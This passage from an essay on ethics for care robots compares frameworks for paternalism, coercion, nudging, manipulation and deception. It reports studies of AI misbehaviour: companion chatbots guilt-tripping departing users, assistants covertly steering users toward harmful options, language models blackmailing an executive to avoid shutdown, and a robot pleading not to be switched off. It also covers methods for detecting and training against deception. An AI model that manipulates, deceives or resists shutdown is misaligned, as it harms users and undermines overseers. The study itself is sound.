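Condition 2: for every life in *M*, there is a life in *Q*′ that is at least as good for each of her goals.

The first condition protects the basic minimum, and the second protects her own idea of a good life. Meeting both does not guarantee that an interaction is permissible.

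Suppose the planner takes over Ada's kitchen. She can now eat what it cooks and see her friends most afternoons, a life that scores 7 for health, 4 for control, 0 for cooking and 9 for friends. This life meets Condition 1, since neither health nor control is below 4, and it is better than the life of ready meals and friends. But the takeover breaks Condition 2, because no remaining life gives her 8 for cooking.

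The helper robot carries the shopping and lifts the heavy pans. If Ada cooks for herself, she now has the energy to go out sometimes, and her score for friends rises from 2 to 5. If she cooks for friends, she no longer exhausts herself, so she gets 5 for health and 7 for each of her goals. She can still choose ready meals and afternoons out. The helper meets both conditions and improves two of her best lives.

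Condition 2 is very strict. If a robot's help raised Ada's score for friends from 2 to 10 but lowered her best available score for cooking from 8 to 7, it would break the condition even if she were delighted with the exchange, because the condition does not mention consent. An off switch solves much of this problem, because if Ada can send the planner away at any time, all four of her old lives remain in *Q*. But she might forget how to cook after a year without practice. London and Heidari acknowledge that people gain and lose skills over time, but their model covers only a single interaction.

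The conditions also apply to people who never use the robot. They rule out an assistant that repeatedly freezes a bystander, as one did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Underhill's case is harder. If running his own shop was one of his best lives, the humanoids broke Condition 2 simply by outcompeting him, but so would a human rival who opened a better shop. The model has no rule for weighing one person's best lives against another's, and London and Heidari leave that to a theory of justice.

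### Weak and meaningful benefit

A robot can easily expand someone's options without doing her much good. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it improves only *Q*, judged by any preference she happens to have. Their example is a voice-controlled speaker that lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone. It gives Ada a new way of doing something, but if music isn't important to her, the best lives open to her stay the same.

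A benefit is meaningful if it improves *Q*∗ or *M*. A rescue system that finds people under collapsed buildings improves *Q*∗, because it helps bring them back above the minimum. The helper improves *M*. London and Heidari show that the same task can be important for different reasons. In their example of grocery planning, a person in the early stages of cognitive decline may love to cook, or may cook only because it lets her keep living at home.

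This distinction matters commercially because almost any product gives somebody a weak benefit. A company could truthfully advertise that its robot expands people's freedom even if it only adds a choice of ringtones. Meaningful benefits carry a different risk, because people come to depend on them. If Ada relies on the helper to live as she wants, a software fault seriously threatens her welfare.

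### The friend on the wrong train

Interfering with a person's choice can sometimes help them. London and Heidari adapt an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman, in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train. His friend grabs his hand and drags him off, which annoys him until he learns which train it was.

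This is paternalism, interfering with someone's choice for his own good. London and Heidari consider it justified under four conditions, the first three of which they take from Goldman. The person interfering must know what the other person would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly. The other person must be unaware of a fact that would change his choice. There must be no way to tell him in the circumstances, for example because the doors are closing. Finally, the burden on him must not outweigh the risk of leaving him alone. The friend may pull his hand, but may not injure him or stop the train from leaving.

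The man with diabetes does not meet these conditions when he reaches for his cake. He knows that the cake is bad for him, and the robot can easily remind him, so the robot may not hold the cupboard shut. But if he were allergic to nuts, didn't know that the cake contained any, and had taken out his hearing aids, the robot would be justified in pushing the fork away from his lips. Such cases are probably rare for a robot that can speak, because the third condition fails whenever a warning would work. Pushing the fork away would still be force, which an absolute ban would forbid.

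London and Heidari caution against designing AI systems to act paternalistically, because a system's estimate of someone's values is likely to be unreliable. The problem grows with the number of robots. If 500 robots each interfered once a week, and each was right nine times out of ten about what its owner would want, they would wrongly override about 50 people every week.

When someone cannot make a decision, a common legal standard requires a proxy to choose what the person would have chosen. London and Heidari take this "substituted judgment" as support for judging help by a person's own values. But their conditions are for competent adults, and many care robots serve people with dementia. Torras notes in *Ethics of Social Robotics* that a patient's state of mind is hard to evaluate and changes over time, so a robot might have to leave a decision to Ada in the morning and to her proxy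 at night.

### Limits that people set for themselves

People sometimes ask a machine to restrict them later. London and Heidari describe software that someone installs before going out drinking, which blocks his messages unless he can solve simple maths problems. An older person might set up a system that disconnects scam calls or stops her from buying gift cards just after one. London and Heidari accept these restrictions because the person starts them, expects a specific kind of behaviour, and limits how long and how far they apply. Torras describes a dieter who sets a robot to distract him between meals or remind him how ashamed he will feel later.

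The man with diabetes could ask his robot after breakfast to keep the cupboard locked until the next morning. If he orders it to open the cupboard at ten that night, the robot has to decide which request to follow. The evening order probably comes from a passing desire that conflicts with the considered values behind his morning request, but he may have thought about it all day and changed his mind. A reasonable compromise might be for the robot to open the cupboard twenty minutes after he asks, so that a craving has time to fade and he can still have the cake if he wants it.

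### A monitor that somebody else wanted

Suppose Ada's son buys a device that records her movements and reports them to him. He values her safety more than her privacy, but she would rather run some risks than have him watch her. London and Heidari use a similar case as an example of unjustified paternalism. Ada understands the danger and has decided to accept it, so her son isn't correcting a mistake, and his good intentions don't justify the monitoring.

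Such a device can easily involve coercion or deception as well. The son coerces Ada, as London and Heidari define coercion, if he gets her to accept the device by threatening to stop helping her, and he deceives her if he hides how much it records. As in this case, a robot's buyer and the person it affects may be different people. A robot that learned its goals from whoever paid for it would learn the son's values and apply them to Ada. Torras similarly points out that somebody has to decide which habits a robot enforces and whom they benefit.

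London and Heidari distinguish exploitation from paternalism by its aim. An exploiter gets someone to do something that brings material gain to the exploiter or a third party, without regard to the exploited person's best lives. This often involves threats or lies, but a person can also freely accept an unfair offer while knowing all its consequences. They count unfair offers as breaches of Condition 1, because affiliation includes being treated as an equal. The condition therefore demands much more than it appears to, since people would have to agree on what is fair before they could apply it.

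Domination is broader and occurs when one party has so much power over another's information or circumstances that the other does what the first wants, whatever her own values. London and Heidari treat unjustified paternalism and exploitation as forms of domination. The Machines in Asimov's story fit this definition, even though their goal was humanity's welfare.

A robot could exploit someone without breaking the two-part design's bans on coercion and deception. Suppose the maker of Elsa's companion robot earns money for every minute she talks to it. The robot never lies to her or threatens her, but it starts its best stories just before her neighbour usually calls. Elsa stays in, and the friendship fades. A welfare objective might prevent this if it counted friendship as part of her best lives.

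### Who sets the minimum, and who knows her values

The model's results depend on numbers that nobody has supplied. In the example, the planner left Ada with 4 for control, which was the minimum. If the minimum had been 5, the planner would have broken Condition 1 as well. London and Heidari don't set the minimum levels, and they allow them to vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach a level that others can. This is reasonable, but it creates the danger that Nussbaum saw in a shorter list. If a care company decides that a resident can't control much of her life, it also lowers the standard that its robot must meet.

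Condition 1 also does not cover people who are already below the minimum, as many frail people may be. For them, London and Heidari add a minimal duty not to worsen their access to basic capabilities. A robot could meet this duty by leaving that access unchanged.

Considered values are even harder to establish than thresholds. London and Heidari separate them from passing preferences, but a robot mostly sees people's behavior, which both influence. When Ada stays up late cooking for friends, the robot might take this as her idea of a good life or as a failure to think about tomorrow. A robot that gave her health high priority could dismiss every inconvenient choice as a passing preference. A confident robot could therefore override people's own values by using a distinction meant to protect them.

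People's values also change, but London and Heidari treat them as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. If values are fixed, Sledge's operation plainly breaks Condition 2, since he can no longer live in any of the ways he cared about before it. But a robot that assumed fixed values would also hold Ada to her old love of cooking after she had genuinely lost interest. To tell the two cases apart, the robot would again have to consider how the person's values changed.

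London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. They say they do not intend it as software that checks compliance automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties for anyone who tries to build that. The size of *Q* alone would be a problem, because even if a way of living consisted of just 20 yes-or-no habits, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to compare. Designers can still use the model to choose which questions to ask Ada before they build anything.

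### The case for ignoring goals

Heitzig and Potham think a robot should avoid most of these questions. They object that London and Heidari's approach requires a deep understanding of what human activities mean, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. People's actual goals change, and a robot may be unable to identify them from behaviour, so Heitzig and Potham's measure counts possible goals. Their working hypothesis is that an AI system can be both safe and useful without knowing people's actual goals.

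The approach has an advantage in the home. A robot that doesn't claim to know what Ada truly wants has no basis for telling her she doesn't really want her cake, and it cannot mistake her son's values for hers.

Keeping a person's options open can still conflict with what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops a method for this kind of assistance, says the main safety risk arises when pursuing one goal limits the person's capacity to pursue others. Ada might want to sell her house and move in with her sister. That would close off many options, so a robot that only tried to preserve them would have a reason to make the sale difficult.

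Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show a further problem with measures that leave out goals entirely, as Klyubin's does. They prove that

*B* ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

*B* rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. When *B* is high, goal revelation and empowerment are guaranteed to be at least as high. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee a high *B*, since a person can have a lot of empowerment and still be unable to get anything she wants.

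Suppose Ada is in bed and might want a drink, the toilet, some fresh air or a call to a friend. One remote control has four buttons, one for each, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. Another sets her lamp to any of 1,024 colours, which gives her 10 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would hand her the lamp control. Now suppose somebody rewires the first remote so that every button brings the wrong thing. Ada would never get what she wanted, but an observer who knew the wiring could still work out what that was each time, so goal revelation would stay at 2 bits. Only a measure of whether she attains her goals would detect the fault.

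In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the three measures were correlated but ranked the same situation best only about half the time. They don't claim that any one measure would be a safe objective by itself. Their result supports counting attainable goals, as Heitzig and Potham do, but somebody still has to choose which goals to count. London and Heidari try to base that choice on what matters to the person by distinguishing weak from meaningful benefit.

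Heitzig and Potham hope to get a general list of human goals from language models instead of collecting data on each individual. That weakens their objection, because a model that can produce such a list already encodes a good deal about what human activities mean. The list would also reflect what people commonly want, so it would surely include seeing friends but might leave out goals specific to Ada.

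The two approaches also fail differently. A robot that ignores goals may protect options nobody wants or get in the way of a commitment. A robot that relies on considered values may override someone for the sake of values she doesn't hold. The second failure seems worse in a person's own home. Designers could reduce that risk by letting the robot use its beliefs about Ada's values to decide what help to offer, but not when to overrule her.

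## Coercion: how it differs from force, offers, nudges and persuasion

A robot that may not overrule Ada can still put pressure on her. Suppose its job is to see that she bathes regularly, and tonight she doesn't want to. It could lift her into the water by force. It could threaten to stop fetching her groceries, or offer to play her favourite records while she soaks. It could nudge her by running the bath and laying out a warm towel, or persuade her by pointing out that the rash on her leg clears up when she washes it. A ban on coercion clearly forbids lifting her in and allows the remark about the rash, but the threat, the offer and the nudge are harder to tell apart than they look.

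### Force and threats

Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion, which moves or confines someone's body, from volitional coercion, which arranges her situation so that she has to act in a certain way to avoid harm. Most philosophers since 1969 have concentrated on threats, following Robert Nozick's article of that year. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, his analysis has six conditions. The robot coerces Ada into bathing if and only if:

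1. It aims to keep her from refusing.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim indicates that, if she refuses, the robot will do something that makes refusing less attractive to her than bathing.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She takes the bath.
6. Part of her reason is to make it less likely that the robot will do what it announced.

On Nozick's analysis, lifting Ada into the bath isn't coercion, because she doesn't choose anything. A robot forbidden only to coerce in Nozick's sense would be allowed to hold the cupboard shut against the man with diabetes. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had already counted force as coercion in 1966. By his definition, a robot uses force on a man if it prevents him, despite all his efforts, from doing something he could otherwise have done by himself.

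London and Heidari also count both force and threats as coercion. In their model, one party coerces another by using force on her, or by threatening to leave her with a worse set of possible lives, when it has no independent right to do so. Anderson, in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, treats force and threats as two ways for a powerful party to enforce its decisions on a weaker one. This approach fits robots well, because a robot that can lift Ada doesn't have to say so for her to take its strength into account.

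Nozick's requirement that the coercer communicate a claim fits robots less well. A robot that learns by trial and error might find that Ada bathes more often if it skips the shopping each time she refuses. She would learn the pattern from the empty fridge, even if the robot never mentioned it. Designers should therefore test what the robot does after a refusal, as well as what it says.

### The baseline problem

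Suppose an evening without a bath is worth 5 to Ada if the robot keeps fetching her groceries, and 2 if it stops. An evening with a bath and groceries is worth 4. If the robot would fetch the groceries either way, she would skip the bath. The robot then tells her it will fetch them only if she bathes. Refusing is now worth 2 and bathing is still worth 4, so she bathes.

If the care company has promised Ada her groceries and always delivered them, the robot has threatened her. But if nobody owes her groceries and the robot has never fetched any, refusing the bath would have been worth 2 to her even if the robot had said nothing. In that case, the same words offer her a new service in exchange for a bath.

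The test compares what the robot will do after a refusal with a baseline, the situation against which we judge whether she ends up worse off. The robot's proposal is a threat if

*V*(refuse; π) < *V*(refuse; π₀)

where *V* is the value to Ada of refusing, π is the policy the robot proposes to follow, and π₀ is its policy at the baseline. With the promised groceries, 2 is less than 5, so this is a threat. Without the promise or the habit, the test compares 2 with 2, so it isn't.

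Stevens's *Coercive Offers* (1988) also compares the value of complying. On the figures above, groceries add 3 for Ada and bathing subtracts 1, so bathing without groceries would be worth 1. When nobody owes her groceries, the proposal raises the value of bathing from 1 to 4 and doesn't change the value of refusing, so it is an offer. Philosophers call a proposal that improves one option and worsens the other a "throffer". The robot would make one if it proposed to play records if Ada bathed and to withhold promised groceries if she didn't.

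Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. That can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day proposes to spare him the next beating if he does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

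Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is the standard work on the subject, compares the proposal with what the recipient ought to have, which usually means what she has a right to. Stevens compares the proposal with what would have happened without it. The table applies both of these views, and London and Heidari's, to Ada.

| Ada's groceries | Value of refusing: usual / owed | Nozick | Wertheimer | Stevens | London and Heidari |
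|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised and always delivered | 5 / 5 | threat | threat | threat | threat |
| A free extra, always delivered | 5 / 2 | threat | offer | threat | no threat |
| Promised, but not delivered for a month | 2 / 5 | threat | threat | offer | no threat |
| Neither promised nor delivered | 2 / 2 | offer | offer | offer | no threat |

London and Heidari's column follows from a literal reading of their definition. The company has a right to withdraw a free extra, and having groceries never arrive wasn't one of Ada's options before the robot made its proposal.

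Any account that finds nothing wrong in the third row handles that case poorly, because the company would gain bargaining power by breaking its promise. Stevens answers that some offers are coercive, including the slave owner's. Wertheimer's position is more flexible than one column can show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts several baselines and lets the choice depend on what is at issue.

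Nozick's rule is probably the safest of the four as a constraint on a robot, because it uses the higher of the two figures. The robot then couldn't pressure Ada by breaking a promise or withdrawing a favour. It could still stop shopping because its battery was flat, since that doesn't depend on whether Ada bathes. The company could no longer use free extras as a bargaining tool, but that is a small loss.

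### How bad the alternative must be

Under the second part of Wertheimer's test, even a real threat coerces Ada only if it leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. If her neighbour is happy to do the shopping, refusing the bath is still worth nearly 5, so the robot hasn't coerced her. London and Heidari have no such requirement. They hold that someone can be coerced over an unimportant matter, such as where to sit at an event, but regard this as less serious.

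The disagreement is partly about what the word "coercion" is used for. Kiener gives the example of a person threatened with a broken window unless he kills somebody. The threat wrongfully interferes with him, but it doesn't excuse the killing. Wertheimer drew on legal cases about contracts, confessions and consent, where a court has to decide whether the victim is still bound by what she did. A constraint on a robot concerns only the robot's conduct, so it shouldn't make a threat even if Ada could easily dismiss it. Leaving out the second part also spares the robot from judging how well an 82-year-old could manage without groceries, which it could easily get wrong in its own favour.

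### Why a helpful commitment looks the same

A threat is a policy that makes the robot's behaviour depend on what the person does, but almost everything useful a robot does also depends on what people do. "If you ring the bell, I'll come, and if you don't, I'll stay away" has the same form as the threat "If you bathe, I'll fetch the groceries, and if you don't, I won't." Heitzig and Potham's robot increases people's power largely by making conditional commitments like these. If an engineer banned all conditional policies, the robot could not respond to anything people did.

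Counting Ada's options doesn't distinguish threats from helpful commitments either. If the robot shops regardless, she can choose between a bath with groceries and no bath with groceries. Under the threat, she can choose between a bath with groceries and no bath with no groceries. Each situation gives her 1 bit of empowerment, and also 1 bit on Heitzig and Potham's measure if she can reliably bring about either evening. A robot with freedom as its objective would therefore have no reason to avoid the threat, unless it predicted that an empty fridge would leave her with fewer options later. The loss appears only when someone considers how good the options are and what she could otherwise have expected. This is a good reason to keep the ban on coercion as a separate constraint.

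A true warning passes the test. If the robot tells Ada that her rash may become infected, it describes a risk that exists whatever the robot does, so its policy if she refuses is the same as at the baseline. If the robot made up the risk, the problem is deception.

### Doors, reminders, reports and unpaid rent

Locking the front door while Ada is trying to leave is force by Lucas's definition. It doesn't meet Nozick's conditions, because the robot makes no proposal. If the robot adds that the door will stay locked until she bathes, it also makes a threat. Kiener reports an argument that prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything the guards ask, even when the guards threaten nothing. Ada is likely to feel similarly unable to refuse a polite suggestion from a robot that has just locked the door.

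Endless reminders are harder to classify. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin describe a robot that detects smoke and keeps asking its owner not to smoke, which they say could seem overly intrusive and anger the owner. If Ada had forgotten her bath, the first reminder gives her useful information, but the eleventh doesn't. Suppose each one irritates her enough to lower the value of refusing by 0.1. After ten reminders, refusing is worth 4, the same as bathing. After eleven it is worth 3.9, so she bathes to make the robot stop. Philosophers usually don't count wheedling as coercion, but here the robot has in effect penalized her for each refusal. A mute button would solve most of the problem, because she could then ignore the robot with almost no irritation.

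If the robot says it will tell Ada's son unless she bathes, whether this is a threat depends largely on what it would have told him anyway. It is a threat if the robot would otherwise have kept quiet, but only a reminder if Ada has already agreed to let it send him a weekly summary that includes her baths. Some philosophers who define coercion in moral terms hold that such a threat can be illegitimate even if the robot has a right to report, because it ties the report to an unrelated demand, as a blackmailer does. Stevens also argues that blackmail is a threat whether or not the blackmailer has a duty to reveal the secret. A robot could avoid the difficulty by agreeing with Ada in advance on what it reports and never bargaining over it.

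Now suppose Ada leases the robot and stops paying, and the company disables it. She would prefer to keep it for free, but if her preferences always set the baseline, ordinary business would count as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about customers who don't pay for their electricity. Neither custom nor morality entitles them to free power, so the company's warning that it will cut them off isn't a coercive threat. The same is true of the lease, with two exceptions.

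One exception is timing. If Ada needs the robot to get out of bed, the company may have a right to end the service, but surely not at midnight without notice. The other exception is a demand that goes beyond the rent. London and Heidari worry about firms that control an essential service and threaten to lock users out to extract personal data. A company that disabled a paid-up robot until Ada agreed to share its camera recordings would be coercing her.

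Offers can also be suspect when the party making them has removed the alternatives. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers starvation wages on an island after preventing the workers from building boats. The wages are better than destitution, but Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because it leaves the workers worse off than they could have been if the employer had left them alone. A robot would do something similar if it turned away other delivery services at Ada's door and then offered to do her shopping on its own terms.

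Underhill's case in Williamson's story is less clear. The humanoids offered him care in return for his property. Zimmerman would probably call this exploitation, unless they had also blocked his way out. Joan McGregor, who looks at bargaining power instead of baselines, could call it coercion, because he depended on the humanoids and they took advantage of that.

### Nudges and manipulation

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word "nudge" in 2008, use it only for influences that don't block a choice or make it significantly harder. One of their examples is the cash machine that returns the card before it dispenses the money, so that fewer people leave their cards behind. Ada's warm towel is also a nudge, because it makes the bath a little easier to start while refusing is still worth 5.

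Borenstein and Arkin expect robots to nudge people more effectively than phones do, because a robot has a body. It can cross its arms, tilt its head, stand near something, or tap somebody on the shoulder. They cite evidence that people comply more readily when a robot shows emotion while making a request. Designers can also control a robot's behaviour more precisely than anyone can control another person's.

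Borenstein and Arkin are mainly interested in nudges that benefit someone other than the robot's owner. A robot might encourage its owner to give to charity, or tap a parent who is working while a child sits alone in front of the television. The parent might reasonably resent this. They do not decide whether such robots are acceptable, but they point out that paternalism can't justify them, since the nudges aren't for the owner's own good.

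They distinguish positive nudges, such as praise, from negative ones, such as a show of disappointment. Negative nudges are closer to coercion. Kiener mentions researchers in El Paso who put mirrors in shopping trolleys to make shoppers more aware of their weight. The philosopher Bryce Caloia argues that the resulting shame could be severe enough to make the mirrors coercive. If the robot sighed at every biscuit Ada took, the sighs could have the same effect as the endless reminders.

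How easily she can escape the nudges also matters. Borenstein and Arkin describe robots that nudge only if their owners switch nudging on, robots that nudge until their owners switch it off, and robots that give their owners no choice. They justify removing the choice by the good of society, as with speed limiters in some cars. In a home, a nudge that the owner can't switch off would lose much of what separates it from pressure. Opt-in nudging suits people who want help with their habits. Nudging by default would reach more people, including those who never noticed that they could switch it off.

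Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and it can work without threats or false statements. Suppose the robot learns that Ada agrees to almost anything when she is drowsy, so it starts asking about baths at ten at night. She loses no options, and everything it says is true. A rough test is whether the influence would still work if the robot explained it to her. Ada could know why the towel was there and still enjoy it, but if she knew why the robot always asked at ten, she would probably be annoyed and start refusing.

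The two-part design doesn't ban manipulation as such. The usual definitions of coercion exclude emotional manipulation, and a ban on deception wouldn't apply to the drowsy requests unless the robot hid what it was doing. A penalty in the freedom objective wouldn't rule out manipulation either. The experiments on people and machines suggest this is a serious gap.

### What happens when machines apply pressure

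Denise Geiskkovitch and colleagues studied obedience to robots in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (2016). In the basic experiment, people renamed computer files by hand, in larger and larger batches. The researchers told them they could stop whenever they liked, but when they tried to, either a human experimenter or a NAO robot, secretly controlled by a person, urged them to go on. Twelve of the 14 people with the human experimenter worked for the full 80 minutes, as did six of the 13 with the robot.

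The participants complied without being coerced, since the robot had no penalty to impose and they could leave with nothing worse than some awkwardness. The groups were small, and the people who obeyed the robot may have been obeying the university that put it in charge. Still, nearly half of them kept doing a pointless job because a small plastic robot told them to. A household robot might need very little pressure to get people to comply.

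Julian De Freitas and colleagues found much clearer manipulation in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. The chatbots answered roughly two in five with an emotional tactic, such as making users feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something interesting they were about to miss, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments with American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did, so a company would have been wrong to treat the longer conversations as a sign of welfare.

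The users could still close the app, so none of this was coercion in the strict sense. The guilt-inducing replies came closest. The philosopher Stephen White argues that conditional threats wrong people by making them responsible for what the threatener does, and that this also explains what is wrong with emotional blackmail. Some chatbots described their characters grabbing the user's arm to stop them from leaving. This was only text, but a robot that did it would be using force.

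Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested covert steering in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some assistants had hidden instructions to promote an option that was bad for the user. About 60 per cent of people with these assistants moved towards harmful financial options, compared with 36 per cent of those with a neutral assistant. For emotional decisions, the figures were about 42 and 13 per cent. This was manipulation, and the hidden aim arguably made it deception too. The decisions were hypothetical, so people may have given in more easily than they would with their own savings.

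Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the clearest case of a machine making a threat. Researchers gave language models control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the models down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so at similar rates. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so these figures don't measure how often models would blackmail people in normal use.

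Nozick's fifth condition requires that a threat succeed to count as coercion. No real executive gave in, so by that condition no coercion took place. Most philosophers agree with Nozick that coercion has to succeed. Others reply that a threat may fail only because of the victim's mood that day, which doesn't depend on what the coercer did. This second view is clearly right for a constraint on robots, since a rule against only successful threats would not forbid a threat until it had worked.

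Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) studied a gentler way for a machine to avoid being switched off, in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactors from switching the robot off?* After working with a NAO robot, 85 people learned that they could switch it off if they wanted to. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said that it was afraid. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, and the others took longer to switch it off than the 42 people who heard no objection, all of whom switched it off.

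The robot manipulated people through their sympathy, but it didn't coerce them, because it threatened nobody and left the switch within reach. Heitzig and Potham's robot could disable its own destroy button, but a robot that pleads well enough to keep people from pressing the button wouldn't need to. A ban on coercion would allow the pleading, and a ban on deception would stop it only if a robot without feelings counts as deceiving people when it says it is afraid.

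## Deception: false statements, hidden functions and robots that seem to feel

The robot that begged people not to switch it off told them it was afraid. This was false, but many of them probably knew that a small plastic robot cannot be afraid. Whether it deceived them depends on the definition of deception, and writers on robots disagree about whether deception requires an intention to deceive, a false belief in the person deceived, or only that somebody else has steered that person's choice.

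Under the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A robot that passes on the wrong bus time in good faith has made a mistake, and a robot whose lie nobody believes has only tried to deceive.

According to London and Heidari, one party deceives another by shaping the information available to her so that she chooses what the deceiver prefers instead of what she would have preferred. Suppose a robot is trying to keep Ada at home. It could hide the concert down the road by not mentioning it, make it seem harder to reach than it is by telling her that the bus has stopped running, or make it seem worse than it is by telling her that the pianist is bad. This account fits well with a freedom objective because it ties deception to lost options, but it leaves out lies that don't change her choice. If the robot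 tells Ada that it loved the smell of her soup, and she would have made the soup again anyway, it hasn't deceived her in this sense.

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) do not require deception to be intentional. They focus on the person deceived and argue, with examples from humans and animals, that false beliefs can arise without anyone intending them. Birds avoid hoverflies, for instance, because they have stripes like a wasp's, though the flies don't intend to deceive. With this kind of definition, engineers don't have to ask what a machine intends, but almost any robot with a face will count as deceiving somebody.

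### Reading intention and belief from behaviour

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by what an agent does and what it would do if things were different. This avoids the need to look into a machine's mind, which a ban on intentional deception would otherwise seem to require. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game with arrows from causes to effects. In this framework, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

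*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) explains the definitions with a war game. One player, the signaller, has a 90 per cent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. Its opponent sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

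Suppose the opponent attacks whenever the signaller retreats. The signaller's scores are then as follows.

| | Honest policy: retreat when weak | Bluff: always defend |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller is strong (90%) | 3 | 3 |
| Signaller is weak (10%) | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.8** | **2.9** |

Bluffing gives a slightly better result. The opponent still does best by sparing anyone who defends, because nine in ten defenders are strong. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

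Ward and colleagues' definitions apply to the bluff in three steps:

1. **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent holds back, just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. Had it seen weakness, it would have attacked. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false.
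2. **Intention.** An agent intends a result if that result is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, suppose the result were guaranteed. If the opponent were certain never to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and score 3 instead of 2. It therefore bluffs in order to prevent the attack.
3. **Deception.** The signaller deceives its opponent about a statement if it intentionally causes the opponent's decision, the opponent falsely believes the statement, and the signaller does not believe it. All of this holds whenever a bluffing signaller is weak.

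A deceiver can meet the requirement that it "does not believe" the statement without believing that the statement is false. The bluffer defends whether it is strong or weak, so on the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. This makes the requirement easier to apply to language models. If a model praises every poem to win good ratings, nobody has to show that it privately dislikes one of them. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment that claimed failed bookings had gone through would also count as deceptive, provided that users acted on the claim.

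This test for belief is stricter than the everyday one, because a false belief counts only if it affects what the victim does. For example, Elsa may believe, in the everyday sense, that her companion robot cares about her. If she would go on talking to it every evening after learning that it feels nothing, by this test she doesn't believe that it cares, and it hasn't deceived her. Most people would say that she is mistaken either way, but the test gives researchers something they can observe.

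It also implies that the begging robot would deceive some people but not others. Suppose the robot had learned to say it was afraid because this kept people from pressing the switch. It would have deceived people who would have pressed the switch if they had known it felt nothing, but not people who already knew this and left it on because they felt uncomfortable.

### Training an agent not to deceive

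One remedy uses path-specific objectives, a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2022. Engineers remove an arrow from the diagram during training, so that the agent learns as if it could not affect some part of the world. In the war game, they remove the arrow that runs from the signaller's choice to the opponent's decision. The signaller then gains nothing by bluffing. It earns its extra point by defending when strong and retreating when weak, so it learns the honest policy.

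But this method removes honest influence too. Sahbane and colleagues show this with another game, in which the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to a partner, who bets on what the number is. The signaller usually scores when the partner is right, but in one round out of ten, on average, it would score more if the partner bet on the next number up. The signaller can score only by influencing the partner, so an agent trained with the arrow removed learns nothing. A household robot trained this way could never learn to remind the man with diabetes of his doctor's advice, because a reminder works only by changing what he does.

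Sahbane and colleagues therefore tried shielding, which means checking for unsafe behaviour and replacing it with safe behaviour. Their agent starts with a policy known to be honest. When it finds a policy that scores better, a program checks every possible setting of the game for one in which the conditions for deception hold. The agent may adopt the new policy only if the program finds no such setting.

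| | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceives | deceives |
| Path-specific objective | best honest policy | learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | best honest policy | best honest policy |

These are toy results, as Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge. Each game lasts one round, the other player never changes its policy, and the number game has only six settings to check. A home described by 30 yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion settings. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample, but this could miss rare lies, and the lies in both games were profitable because they were rare. A fixed opponent is also unrealistic, since Ada would presumably stop trusting a robot she had caught lying.

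The program also checks only one statement at a time, and designers have to list the false beliefs they are worried about. A robot could pass every check on what it tells Ada about her medicines and still mislead her about her son.

### Danaher's three types

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher thinks that the traditional definitions of deception are confusing when applied to robots, partly because robots may mislead people about whether they have intentions and beliefs. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of such signals, and this serves a further purpose, either the robot's own or that of someone behind it. The signal can be a sentence, a gesture or the robot's appearance.

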